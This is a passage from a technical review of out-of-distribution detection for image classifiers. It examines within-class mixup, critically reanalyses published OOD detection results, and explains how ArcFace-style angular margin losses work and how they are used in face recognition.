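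## Mixup within a class

Within-class mixup averages two images of the same class and keeps that class as the label. A blend of two dog images is still labelled "dog", so the method avoids the soft labels that hurt logit scores in ordinary mixup. Its supporters also expect the blends to make each class's features cluster more tightly. Ravikumar and colleagues at Purdue University tried the method in 2020 together with an extra class for noise. In 2023 they published a second study on how widely the feature vectors of a class spread in direction.

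### The algorithm

For each training image $x_i$ of class $c$, the method draws a second image $x_j$ at random from the same class and a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It averages the two images pixel by pixel and computes the usual cross-entropy with the label $c$:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad L = -\log p_c(\tilde x)$$

Here $p_c(\tilde x)$ is the softmax probability that the network gives to class $c$. Ordinary mixup does this whenever it draws two images of one class, because the average of two identical labels is the same label, but such pairs are rare. *SynerMix* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calculated that about 9% of pairs share a class with 16 classes and batches of 32 images, and below 2% with 128 classes and batches of 128. The 9% seems to include images that the shuffle pairs with themselves, since 16 equal classes would otherwise give about 6%.

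Many implementations of mixup pair images within the current batch, but in a random batch of 128 images from 100 equally sized classes, about 28% of the images have no partner from their own class. An implementation can instead draw partners from the whole training set or, as Xu and colleagues do, add images to each batch until every class in it has at least two. Either method can produce many blends, since a class with 450 training images has about 101,000 distinct pairs, and each pair gives a different blend for every value of $\lambda$.

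### What a fixed label can enforce

The blends constrain the network less than their number suggests. The argument for this is a derivation from the definition of the loss, and it does not come from the studies of within-class mixup. For an input with label $c$, cross-entropy in terms of the logits is

$$\ell(f,c) = -f_c + \log\sum_j e^{f_j}$$

The first term is linear in the logits and the second is convex, so the loss is convex. To verify this, move the logits along any direction $v$. The second derivative of the loss is then the variance of the numbers $v_k$ under the softmax probabilities $p_k$, and a variance is never negative:

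$$\sum_k p_k v_k^2 - \Bigl(\sum_k p_k v_k\Bigr)^2 \ge 0$$

Now take a purely linear model, $f(x) = Wx + b$. The logits of a blend are the same blend of the two images' logits, and convexity gives

$$\ell(f(\tilde x),c) \le \lambda\,\ell(f(x_i),c) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(x_j),c)$$

Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a lead of 1 on one image and 5 on another. The losses are 0.313 and 0.007, which average 0.160. An equal blend of the two images has a lead of 3 and a loss of only 0.049.

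Every image is equally likely to be either partner in a blend, so a linear model's average loss on the blends cannot exceed its average loss on the originals, whatever its weights. A linear model that fits the originals therefore also fits the blends. Training on blends alone may even make the model fit the originals less well. If all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely, the blends of a class have the same mean as its images but only two thirds of their variance, so the training data are less spread out than the images the model will classify in use.

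This argument requires the label to stay fixed. Suppose a linear model gives class 1 a lead of 5 over class 2 on an image of class 1, and a lead of −5 on an image of class 2. Both losses are 0.007. An equal blend of the two images has a lead of 0 and a label of one half for each class, so its loss is 0.693. Across-class mixup can therefore constrain even a linear model, but it does not necessarily move the boundary between the classes. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* shows that for a large class of linear models and linearly separable datasets, mixup leads to the same classifier as standard training.

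### What the hidden layers add

Any new constraint from within-class blends must come through the nonlinear layers of the network. In general,

$$f(\tilde x) = \lambda f(x_i) + (1-\lambda) f(x_j) + r$$

where $r$ is the amount by which the network departs from linearity between the two images. The loss on the blend can exceed the weighted average of the two original losses only if $r$ lowers the logit of the true class relative to at least one other class.

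A network with two ReLU units can show this. Suppose the input is a single number, class 1 has training examples at −1 and 1, and the network computes the lead of class 1 as $10|x| - 5$, where $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The lead is 5 at both examples, so standard training has little to correct. At the midpoint, 0, the lead is −5 and the network confidently predicts class 2. Within-class mixup puts a training point there with the label of class 1. The loss at that point is 5.007, and the resulting gradient step raises the lead there.

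Ravikumar and colleagues describe this effect as drawing more convex decision boundaries, meaning that the region the network assigns to a class should contain the straight lines between its members. They also expect the boundary to fit more closely around the data. These two aims can conflict, because the smallest convex region around a class includes any hole that the class surrounds. In the example above, the network would confidently assign an unfamiliar input at 0 to class 2 before mixup and to class 1 afterwards, so a detector based on confidence would miss it both times. If real examples of class 2 lie at 0, the blends give the network the wrong label for them. Exact coincidences of this kind must be rare among photographs, which have thousands of pixel values.

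The loss also doesn't force the feature vectors of a class to point in more similar directions. Two dog images can have feature vectors 60 degrees apart that both lie well inside the region for dogs, and the loss stays low if their blend lands anywhere else in that region. Mixup could plausibly still make the class tighter as a side effect, but this would have to be measured. When two dog images are blended at half strength, the details that distinguish them obscure each other, so the network may come to rely on evidence that all dogs share.

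### Three detectors on a ResNet-34

In 2020, Ravikumar and colleagues first tested a small network, LeNet-5, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained one version on the original images and one on same-class blends, and gave both an extra class of Gaussian noise images with the same mean and standard deviation as the digits. With uniform noise as the OOD input, AUROC rose from 0.97 with the original images to 1.00 with the blends, while accuracy on the digits fell from 98.83% to 98.52%. The comparison is fair because both networks had the noise class, but telling digits from noise is easy.

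The main comparison uses ResNet-34, a deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One network had standard training. The other trained on same-class blends and had the extra noise class. Ravikumar and colleagues then applied three detectors to both, namely the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN. The table gives AUROC in percent, with standard training first in each cell:

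| ID set | OOD set | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.21 → 90.30 | 98.67 → 97.94 | 97.19 → 93.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.73 → 89.82 | 97.97 → 99.07 | 92.68 → 93.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.51 → 90.24 | 98.69 → 99.40 | 92.27 → 94.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.79 → 74.24 | 98.13 → 96.82 | 89.34 → 74.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 65.45 → 70.98 | 96.44 → 96.94 | 77.94 → 69.86 |
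| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 66.90 → 73.94 | 97.89 → 98.35 | 80.20 → 73.70 |
| Mean change | | +2.2 points | +0.1 points | −4.9 points |

The paper's text gives the average gain for the softmax probability as 1.29%, which is lower than the average in its table. The six changes in the table add up to 12.93 points, so the 1.29% may come from dividing by ten instead of six.

Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that all three detectors benefit on CIFAR-10 and that only ODIN gets worse on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 claim overstates ODIN's results, which improved on two of the three OOD sets but fell so much on SVHN that the average dropped by 0.1 points. Over all 18 comparisons, the mean change is −0.9 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so readers can't distinguish a change of 0.1 points, or many of the changes of about one point, from chance.

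Much of the decline in AUROC was on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it fell in five of six comparisons and rose by only 0.09 points in the sixth. On TinyImageNet and LSUN, AUROC rose in ten of twelve comparisons, and both exceptions were with ODIN on CIFAR-100. The new training therefore did not consistently make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

On CIFAR-100, ODIN beat the plain softmax probability by 12 to 14 points on every OOD set when applied to the standard network. On the network trained with blends and noise, the two scores were within about a point of each other, and ODIN was slightly behind on two sets, so its temperature and input nudge no longer helped. Perhaps a network that varies more smoothly between same-class images responds similarly to the nudge for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The noise class might also be responsible, since it adds another logit to ODIN's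 softmax. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Soft labels are the likely cause when ODIN's performance drops sharply under across-class mixup, but they cannot be the cause here because there were none.

AUROC and the accuracy of accept-or-reject decisions also changed differently for ODIN. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and LSUN as the OOD set, AUROC fell by 6.5 points, but the detector's accuracy at its best threshold rose from 72.81% to 73.06%. AUROC fell in that case because the score ranked inputs away from the threshold less well.

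The baseline on CIFAR-100 was also weak. In a later comparison, Ravikumar and colleagues quote Lee and colleagues' AUROC figures for the softmax probability of 79.5% on SVHN, 77.2% on TinyImageNet and 75.8% on LSUN. Their own standard network scored between 4 and 12 points lower, and their network with blends and noise also scored lower on all three sets. A gain of 5.5 or 7 points is less impressive when the improved network still scores below another group's standard network. Within-class mixup may have corrected a fault in how that particular baseline was trained.

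### The noise class as a confound

The two ResNet-34 networks seem to differ in both the blends and the noise class. Ravikumar and colleagues gave both MNIST networks a noise class, but they describe the comparison network for CIFAR only as standard training. If that network had no noise class, the table measures the combined effect of the blends and the noise, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Training four networks would separate the effects: one with neither change, one with only the blends, one with only the noise class, and one with both.

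The noise class could matter even though none of the six pairs in the table uses noise as the OOD input. It adds a softmax output that can take probability away from the known classes when an image looks strange. It also changes what the hidden layers learn, because training now includes separating photographs from static. But static is easy to recognise from its pixel-to-pixel variation, and a photograph of a bedroom has little of that. Training on altered noise helped Hein and colleagues on SVHN, where the method loses in the 2020 table, but the two methods differ too much for a firm comparison.

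A network with a noise class has eleven probabilities for CIFAR-10, and Ravikumar and colleagues also do not say whether the score takes the maximum over all eleven or only over the ten known classes. If it covers all eleven, an image that the network confidently labels as noise would count as familiar.

*OpenMix* (2023) includes the kind of control that is missing here, but for the related task of detecting which ID images the classifier has misclassified. The method trains on outlier images, adds a reject class for them, and blends them with ordinary training images. Adding only the reject class gave results about the same as the plain softmax probability or slightly better. Using only the blends, with part of the label spread evenly over the known classes instead of assigned to a reject class, made results noticeably worse. Combining the two changes gave a consistent improvement. These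 results provide little evidence about how Gaussian noise affects OOD detection, but they are a good reason not to assume that the effects of an extra class and of mixing are additive.

### A detector with its own reject class

In the same paper, Ravikumar and colleagues also built a detector. They added a class $k+1$ for outliers to a ResNet-18 with $k$ known classes and trained it on ID and outlier images. They mixed each ID image with another of its class, as before. They mixed the outlier images with one another and with Gaussian noise, and labelled all these blends as class $k+1$. At test time, the detection score is the probability of class $k+1$, and a high score marks the input as OOD.

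The detector takes little computation because one pass through the network gives both the class and the score. Ravikumar and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis detector at about four times the computation of plain classification, partly because it also runs backwards through the network to adjust the input. They intended their detector for small devices, where this difference would matter.

For the CIFAR classifiers the training outliers were SVHN and TinyImageNet, and on these two sets the detector had an AUROC of 0.999. On LSUN, which it had not seen in training, AUROC was 0.920 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 0.716 with CIFAR-100. The published average over nine pairs of ID and OOD sets is 0.954, but in six of the nine the OOD set was also a source of training outliers. Splitting the average changes the picture:

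| Detector | Six pairs with outliers from training | Three pairs with LSUN | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravikumar and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.874 | 0.954 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| ODIN | 0.927 | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Softmax probability | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.869 |

The figures for the other three detectors come from Lee and colleagues. On LSUN the new detector scores barely higher than the softmax probability, and with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set it scores lower, 0.716 against 0.758. The high average mostly reflects ordinary supervised classification.

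Ravikumar and colleagues tested what the noise contributes. Mixing the SVHN and TinyImageNet outliers with Gaussian noise raised AUROC on LSUN from 0.89 to 0.92 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.66 to 0.72 for CIFAR-100, so the noise seems to help the detector generalise a little. In a separate test with CIFAR-10, uniform noise gave a lower AUROC on TinyImageNet than no noise, 0.90 against 0.94. Yet the CIFAR-10 detector detected pure uniform noise better than pure Gaussian noise, at 0.997 against 0.918, even though it had been trained on blends with Gaussian noise.

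All of these variants used same-class mixing for the ID images, so comparing them cannot show whether that mixing helped. The classifier was also poor on CIFAR-100. The paper reports 44.95% accuracy, whereas the ResNet-18 in the original mixup study reached 74.4% with standard training. A network that mislabels more than half of its ID images is not a good base for recognising unfamiliar ones, which may explain some of the failure on LSUN.

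### Angular spread

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Intra-Class Mixup for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that standard training and across-class mixup both leave features with a large angular spread, which makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate, and that within-class mixup reduces this spread. According to the abstract, within-class mixup improves AUROC by 4.68% over standard training and 6.38% over across-class mixup. These are overall figures, given without a breakdown by detector or dataset or any indication of how much the results vary between training runs.

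If the percentages are points of AUROC, across-class mixup did about 1.7 points worse than standard training, which agrees with the drops that Choi and colleagues measured for most logit scores. Within-class mixup's gain over standard training is harder to reconcile with the 2020 tables, where the mean change across the three detectors was −0.9 points. Both studies mix images within a class, so the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of networks, datasets or detectors, or from chance. An average gain of 4.68% can also hide a large drop for one detector, like ODIN's in 2020.

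There are several ways to measure angular spread. A standard one in the statistics of directions scales each of the $n$ feature vectors of a class to length 1, averages them, and takes the length of the result:

$$R_c = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{z_i}{\|z_i\|}\right\|$$

$R_c$ is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they point equally in all directions. Two vectors 60 degrees apart give 0.87. For a large class, $R_c^2$ is approximately the average cosine between two of its members, so $1 - R_c$ can measure spread independently of feature length.

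The measured spread of a class depends as much on the choice of images as on the formula. Averages of feature vectors tend to lie closer to the middle of a class than the vectors themselves, and the features of blended images probably do too. Blended images could therefore show less spread even if the features of ordinary images had not moved. A fair comparison uses unmixed test images for all the networks.

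Training images can also mislead because standard training alone can bring their within-class spread close to zero. When training continues long after the network has learned to classify every training image correctly, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) studies neural collapse under ordinary mixup. In its experiments, the last-layer features of same-class blends lined up with the weight vector of their class, and the class directions were as far apart as possible, with equal angles between every pair (about 96 degrees for ten classes). Blends of two different classes formed channels along the decision boundaries, with the most evenly mixed blends near the middle of each channel.

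The results of *Pushing Boundaries* are compatible with the claim that across-class mixup leaves a large spread, because they concern the blends that the network trains on, and a class can be compact on its training data while its test images scatter widely. The spread may come from the channels, since across-class mixup trains the network to use the directions between classes, and a slightly unusual test image could easily end up in one of them. Within-class mixup creates no such channels, which is perhaps the best argument for it. But standard training doesn't create them either, so the channels could explain an advantage over across-class mixup but not the gain over standard training.

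Even a well-measured reduction in spread would need matching measurements on OOD images, which may land inside the tightened classes.

### An angle to measure

The 2023 study also uses the term "angular margin", which easily leads to confusion. There it means an angle that one can measure in a trained network, between the feature vector of a sample and the normal of the decision boundary, that is, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In a classifier with two classes, the boundary is the set of feature vectors for which both logits are equal, so its normal is the difference of the two weight vectors. The angle is

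$$\phi(z) = \arccos\frac{(w_1 - w_2)^\top z}{\|w_1 - w_2\|\,\|z\|}$$

Take weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and no biases. The feature vector $(3,3)$ lies on the boundary, at 90 degrees to the boundary's normal. The vector $(4,1)$ belongs to class 1 and is at 59 degrees to the normal. A small angle means that the vector points away from the boundary, not that it is aligned with its class. For example, $(5,0)$ points along the first weight vector but is still at 45 degrees to the normal.

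This angle does not appear in the training loss. An additive angular margin loss, by contrast, changes training by adding a fixed angle to the one between a feature vector and its class direction. Some of the same researchers later used this loss in *Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection with Additive Angular Margin Loss* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy). Readers who see "angular margin" in an abstract have to check which of the two it refers to.

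*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* shows that angles can be useful without any special training. It scores an input by the angle between its feature vector and the decision boundaries, measured from the mean of the ID features rather than from the origin. Many networks end in a layer that outputs no negative numbers, so their feature vectors are at most 90 degrees apart when measured from the origin, and all of them share a large common component. Subtracting the mean removes that component. On nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, the score had the lowest false positive rate on five and the best average overall. These networks were not trained with within-class mixup, so the result supports using angles as a score but is not evidence about the training method.

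### Replication, and mixing in feature space

No independent group appears to have repeated either of the Purdue studies on OOD detection. Xu and colleagues describe the 2023 article as reducing the "angular dispersion" of features, but they do not test it, and their own experiments concern accuracy. They also call their method the first to use mixing specifically to make classes more cohesive, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the 2023 article.

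Their method is still informative because it mixes exactly where the convexity argument applies. It computes feature vectors from the original images, without the usual random crops or flips, and randomly blends the vectors of each class in a batch into one synthetic vector. This vector goes straight into the last layer, which is linear. Since the label is fixed, the loss on the synthetic vector cannot exceed the average of the losses on the vectors blended into it, weighted in the same proportions. By the argument above, these blends impose no new constraint on the classifier.

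Xu and colleagues nevertheless report higher accuracy than training without mixing in 15 of 18 experiments, with gains of 0.22% to 3.09% and an average of 1.25%. The bound limits the value of the loss, but training depends on its gradient. In standard training, an image that the network already classifies well receives almost no gradient. When that image is blended with a harder one, both feature vectors receive the same gradient, scaled by their mixing weights, so the easy image's features keep moving along with the hard one's. That could draw a class together even though a perfect classifier would already satisfy everything the blends require.

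The gain might also come from other effects of the added loss. It brings in unaltered images alongside the altered ones, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the randomness of the blends improves training by making the gradients noisier. Their evidence for more cohesive classes includes a t-SNE plot of CIFAR-100 test features. t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances or angles, so tight clusters in the plot do not establish a smaller angular spread.

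Combining within-class and across-class mixing improved accuracy by 1.16% on average over the better of the two alone. Xu and colleagues attribute this to same-class blends tightening the classes and blends of different classes separating them. The combination may be less attractive for a detector, because blends of different classes bring back the soft labels and the channels between classes.

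## How an additive angular margin loss is built

An additive angular margin loss explicitly trains the network to tighten each class, which within-class mixup can do only as a side effect. The loss adds a fixed angle to the angle between each feature vector and its class direction, so the network has to bring the vector closer to that direction than correct classification requires. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) proposed the loss for face recognition in *ArcFace*, and most researchers now call the loss by that name.

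### Leaving only the angles

In an ordinary classifier, the logit of class $k$ depends on the angle $\theta_k$ between the weight vector $w_k$ and the feature vector, the lengths of both vectors, and a bias $b_k$. The first steps remove everything except the angle. Dropping the bias removes an advantage that a class has on every input. Scaling each weight vector to length 1 stops a class from being predicted because its weight vector is long. In a two-class classifier, the decision boundary is then the set of feature vectors with $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, which lies halfway between the two weight vectors.

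The next step scales the feature vector $z$ to length 1 as well, so each logit is a cosine between −1 and 1. That range is too narrow for the softmax. With ten classes, a vector perfectly aligned with its own class and at right angles to the other nine would get a probability of only 0.23. The loss therefore multiplies all the cosines by a constant scale $s$:

$$f_k = s\cos\theta_k$$

According to *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017), ordinary training lowers the loss by lengthening the feature vectors of easy images while neglecting hard ones. Fixing the feature length prevents this, so the network can lower the loss only by changing angles.

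When the loss normalises feature vectors, short ones also get larger gradients. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) points out that poor-quality photographs therefore have more influence on training, because their feature vectors are usually short.

### Adding the margin

The last step changes the logit of the true class $y$. The loss replaces $\cos\theta_y$ with $\cos(\theta_y + m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and leaves all the other logits as they are:

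$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

This is the full ArcFace loss for one training example. In code it takes only a few lines:

1. Scale the feature vector and every weight vector to length 1.
2. Multiply them, without a bias, to get one cosine per class.
3. Pick out the cosine of the true class and take its arccosine to recover the angle.
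4. Add $m$ to the angle and take the cosine again.
5. Put the result back in place of the original true-class cosine.
6. Multiply all the values by $s$ and compute the usual softmax and cross-entropy.

Enlarging the angle for the correct class requires the label, so the procedure applies only in training. At inference, the classifier computes $s\cos\theta_k$ for every class, without a margin.

### An example with two classes

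In this example, a training vector of class 1 is 40° from its own class direction and 60° from the other, with $s = 10$ and $m = 0.3$ radians, or 17.2°.

| | True-class logit | Other logit | True-class probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the margin | $10\cos 40° = 7.66$ | 5.00 | 0.935 | 0.07 |
| With the margin | $10\cos 57.2° = 5.42$ | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The vector is on the correct side of the boundary in both rows, but the margin makes the loss about seven times as high. To see how strongly training turns the vector, differentiate the loss with respect to the true-class angle while keeping the other angle fixed:

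$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_y} = s\,(1-p_y)\sin(\theta_y+m)$$

The loss's derivative is 0.42 per radian without the margin and 3.33 with it, so a correctly classified vector is pushed towards its class direction about eight times as strongly. If the other angle stays at 60°, the loss returns to 0.07 only when the vector is 22.8° from its class direction, 17.2° closer than before.

A vector at 50° from its own class and 60° from the other is also correctly classified, but it fails the stricter rule because 50° plus the 17.2° margin exceeds 60°. The margin lowers its true-class probability from 0.81 to 0.25, so the loss penalizes it as if it were misclassified.

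### Multiplying, subtracting or adding

ArcFace followed two other margin losses for face recognition. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) multiplied the true-class angle by $m$, and *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracted $m$ from the cosine of that angle. The table shows what each loss requires of a class 1 vector in a two-class problem. The rules for class 2 are the same with the angles swapped.

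The two rules leave a gap that belongs to neither class. If the class directions are $\theta_{12}$ apart, the width of this gap in the plane that contains them is $\frac{m-1}{m+1}\theta_{12}$ for SphereFace, $2\arcsin\frac{m}{2\sin(\theta_{12}/2)}$ for CosFace and $m$ for ArcFace. The last columns use the margins that worked best for Deng and colleagues, which were 1.35 for SphereFace, 0.35 for CosFace and 0.5 for ArcFace.

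| Loss | True-class logit | Rule for class 1 | Gap at $\theta_{12}=60°$ | Gap at 90° | Gap at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | $s\cos(m\theta_y)$ | $m\theta_1 < \theta_2$ | 9° | 13° | 18° |
| CosFace | $s(\cos\theta_y - m)$ | $\cos\theta_1 - m > \cos\theta_2$ | 41° | 29° | 23° |
| ArcFace | $s\cos(\theta_y+m)$ | $\theta_1 + m < \theta_2$ | 29° | 29° | 29° |

Of these losses, only ArcFace has a constant angular gap. Wang and colleagues criticise SphereFace for leaving the smallest gap between the most similar classes, where confusion is most likely. Their own loss requires a constant difference in cosine, which corresponds to a wider angle when the classes are close. With $m = 0.35$, even a vector that points exactly along its own class direction fails this requirement if the class directions are less than about 49° apart.

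The entry for SphereFace is a simplification. The original loss kept the feature length $\|z\|$ in place of $s$. It also needed a correction, because $\cos(m\theta)$ starts to rise again once $m\theta$ passes 180°. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a function that keeps falling:

$$\psi(\theta) = (-1)^k\cos(m\theta) - 2k, \qquad \theta\in\left[\tfrac{k\pi}{m},\tfrac{(k+1)\pi}{m}\right]$$

Here $m$ is a whole number and $k$ runs from 0 to $m-1$. Training was unstable, so Liu, Wen and colleagues combined the loss with ordinary softmax, which weakened the margin. In *SphereFace Revived* (2021), they estimate that their original setting of $m = 4$ amounted to about 1.4 in practice.

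Deng and colleagues compared the losses on the same network and training photographs. On CFP-FP, a test of whether a frontal photograph and a profile show the same person, ordinary softmax was 94.39% accurate. Normalising weights and features without a margin gave 89.79%, while SphereFace reached 94.38%, CosFace 95.44% and ArcFace 95.56%. Since normalisation alone lowered accuracy, the margin accounts for the gain. The difference between CosFace and ArcFace is small, and *SphereFace Revived* also reports that different types of margin perform similarly.

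### A single formula, and the case near 180°

*SphereFace Revived* describes all three losses with one function. If $\psi$ turns the true-class angle into a value and $\eta$ does the same for the other classes, the characteristic function is their difference:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \eta(\theta) - \psi(\theta)$$

With $\eta(\theta) = \cos\theta$, the loss for one example becomes

$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,s(\cos\theta_j - \cos\theta_y + \Delta(\theta_y))}\Bigr)$$

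If $\Delta$ is zero, this is the normalised softmax loss without a margin. If $\Delta$ is positive, the true class has to win by that amount, and the network needs a smaller $\theta_y$ to reach the same loss. A negative $\Delta$ makes the task easier than ordinary classification. For CosFace, $\Delta$ is the constant $m$. For ArcFace it depends on the angle:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \cos\theta - \cos(\theta+m) = 2\sin\tfrac{m}{2}\,\sin\bigl(\theta+\tfrac{m}{2}\bigr)$$

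This turns negative when $\theta$ exceeds $180° - m/2$. With $m = 0.5$ radians, or 28.6°, the sign changes at 165.7°, and at 180° the true class gets a bonus of 0.12 instead of a penalty. The direction of the push reverses at a smaller angle, $180° - m$, which is 151.4° here. Beyond that angle, $\cos(\theta+m)$ rises as the vector moves away from its class, so moving further away lowers the loss.

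Vectors that far from their class direction are rare. Deng and colleagues found that the true-class angles start at around 90° and end at around 30° during training. *SphereFace Revived* treats a positive $\Delta$ at every angle as sufficient for a margin but not necessary, because $\Delta$ only needs to be positive at the angles that occur.

In *AirFace*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) nevertheless considered the reversal a practical weakness. When they used ArcFace to train a small network with 128-dimensional features from scratch, training diverged after about 1,600 steps. Their alternative, which trained without trouble, replaces the cosine with a linear function of the angle, so the true-class logit is $s(\pi - 2(\theta_y+m))/\pi$ and falls steadily at all angles.

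The reversal probably does not explain the divergence, at least at the start of training, because random directions in 128 dimensions are usually within about 5° of a right angle, far from 151°. A very high initial loss may matter more. With the 10,575 people in their training set, $s = 64$, $m = 0.5$ and all angles at 90°, the loss starts at about 40, compared with 9.3 without the margin. Li and colleagues got ArcFace to converge by first training without a margin, and its accuracy was then nearly the same as that of their own loss.

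### What the scale and the margin do

The scale $s$ determines how quickly probability changes with angle. In *AdaCos*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) observed that the angles to the wrong classes stay near 90° throughout training. With $C$ classes and no margin, the true-class probability is then approximately

$$p_y \approx \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{e^{s\cos\theta_y} + C - 1}$$

If $s$ is too small, even a perfectly aligned vector cannot get a high probability. With 20,000 classes and $s = 10$, a vector that points exactly along its class direction gets a probability of only 0.52, and training keeps penalising it although no better angle exists. If $s$ is too large, poorly aligned vectors already get a high probability. With 2,000 classes and $s = 64$, a vector 80° from its class direction gets 0.97, so training moves it very little.

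Wang and colleagues derived a lower bound for the scale. If a vector at the centre of its class is to get at least probability $P$, and the class directions are spread as widely as possible, then

$$s \ge \frac{C-1}{C}\log\frac{(C-1)P}{1-P}$$

For $P = 0.99$, this gives 6.1 with ten classes and 9.1 with a hundred. Face datasets need larger values because they have many more classes, and Deng and colleagues used 64.

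The margin $m$ shifts the probability curve towards smaller angles. With $s = 64$ and 10,575 classes, the true-class probability reaches one half at 81.7° without a margin and at 53.0° with a margin of 0.5 radians. The margin therefore restores the gradient for reducing the angle further, which a large scale removes. If the margin is too small, the loss is close to the normalised softmax, which gave the worst accuracy on CFP-FP.

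Training struggles to converge if the margin is too large. With $s = 30$, 2,000 classes and $m = 1$ radian, a vector only 30° from its class direction gets a probability of 0.2%, so nearly every example has a high loss, even if its vector is close to the right direction. CosFace failed to converge above $m = 0.45$ on the 10,575 people, although the theoretical limit for widely spread classes is slightly above 1. The exact value matters less within the workable range. For ArcFace margins between 0.4 and 0.55, accuracy on CFP-FP stayed between 95.32% and 95.56%.

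Scale and margin partly offset each other, so tuning one with the other fixed can give a misleading optimum. *SphereFace Revived* searched over both for an improved multiplicative margin, and the best $m$ rose from 1.1 at $s = 20$ to 1.5 at $s = 60$. Copying $s = 64$ from face recognition to a problem with ten classes may therefore require a different margin.

### People who are absent from training

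Face recognition needs compact classes because the people it has to identify are usually not in the training set. A company may train a network on thousands of celebrities and then use it to unlock its customers' phones. The network's final layer has a weight vector for each celebrity and none for the customers, so developers discard that layer. The system instead compares two images by the cosine between their feature vectors, and treats them as photographs of the same person if the cosine is above a threshold.

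Training for ordinary classification does not make features suitable for such comparisons. Suppose two class directions are 90° apart. Two photographs of the first person may lie 40° on either side of that person's direction, 80° from each other, and the classifier labels both correctly. A photograph of the second person may lie just across the boundary, 10° from one of them. Any cosine threshold that accepts the two photographs of the first person then also accepts this pair of different people. In *SphereFace*, Liu and colleagues say that, ideally, the largest distance within any class should be smaller than the smallest distance between classes.

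Deng and colleagues measured how far ArcFace moves features in this direction. In the table, spread is the mean angle between a feature vector and the mean direction of that person's features. Separation is the mean angle between a person's mean direction and the nearest mean direction of another person. LFW is a test set of people who were not in the training data.

| | Normalised softmax | ArcFace |
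|---|---|---|
| Spread, training people | 50.5° | 38.5° |
| Spread, people in LFW | 34.0° | 28.1° |
| Separation, training people | 59.2° | 65.8° |
| Separation, people in LFW | 65.6° | 66.6° |

The tighter clusters carry over to people not seen in training, but the wider separation hardly does. A small spread within classes also does not guarantee free space between them. Deng and colleagues tested another loss that penalised the true-class angle directly, without a margin. It reduced the spread on the training people to 17.5° but pulled their mean directions to within 24.1° of each other.

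The mean features also line up better with the classifier's weights under ArcFace. The angle between a person's weight vector and mean feature direction was 44.3° with the normalised softmax and 14.3° with ArcFace. This matters for detectors that measure angles to the weight vectors, because those vectors can represent the classes poorly after ordinary training.

### Comparing two faces and rejecting a class

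Features that work well for comparing unseen faces may still fail to reject an unseen class. Comparing faces means deciding whether two inputs belong together, and neither has to resemble a training class. An OOD detector has to decide whether a single input belongs to any known class. A network could map each new person to its own tight cluster right next to the direction of someone in the training set. It would tell the new people apart, but a detector would accept all of them as known.

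Open-set face identification is closer to OOD detection. The system searches a gallery of enrolled people for the person in a photograph and must reject anyone who is not enrolled. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, argue that a threshold on comparison scores does not solve this problem well, despite a widespread belief that it does. In their experiments, a method that models the extreme values of the distances did better. The task has also been studied far less than comparison. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) found very few datasets for it, and *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that it still has no standard protocol.

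Networks trained with a margin did better in the available results. In *SphereFace Revived*, Liu and colleagues report identification results on IJB-C, a large set of photographs and video frames, at a false positive rate of 1%. The normalised softmax correctly identified 78.0% of the enrolled people, CosFace 84.6% and ArcFace 88.8%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the softmax network used a scale of 30 and the others used 64.

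Even this task differs from OOD detection in a classifier. The gallery consists of stored photographs, usually of people who were not in the training set, whereas the margin loss has tightened the features of a classifier's known classes. Every input is also a face, so the task corresponds to near-OOD detection at most. It has no equivalent of showing a house number to an animal classifier.

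## Angular margin training for out-of-distribution detection

In a 2025 CVPR workshop paper, Ravikumar and colleagues applied the additive angular margin to OOD detection. Contrary to their expectations, margin-trained networks detected OOD inputs poorly when used in the usual way. Detection improved when they computed the logits at test time with the feature length restored, since the loss removes it during training. Two earlier methods, which normalise features in training without adding a margin, help to show how much of the improvement comes from the length and how much from the margin.

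### Why the margin did not help by itself

The case for an angular margin rests on the assumption that OOD inputs land closer to the decision boundary than ID inputs do. The margin pushes ID feature vectors further from the boundary, which should widen the gap between the two groups. But a loss on ID data alone cannot prevent OOD feature vectors from moving too.

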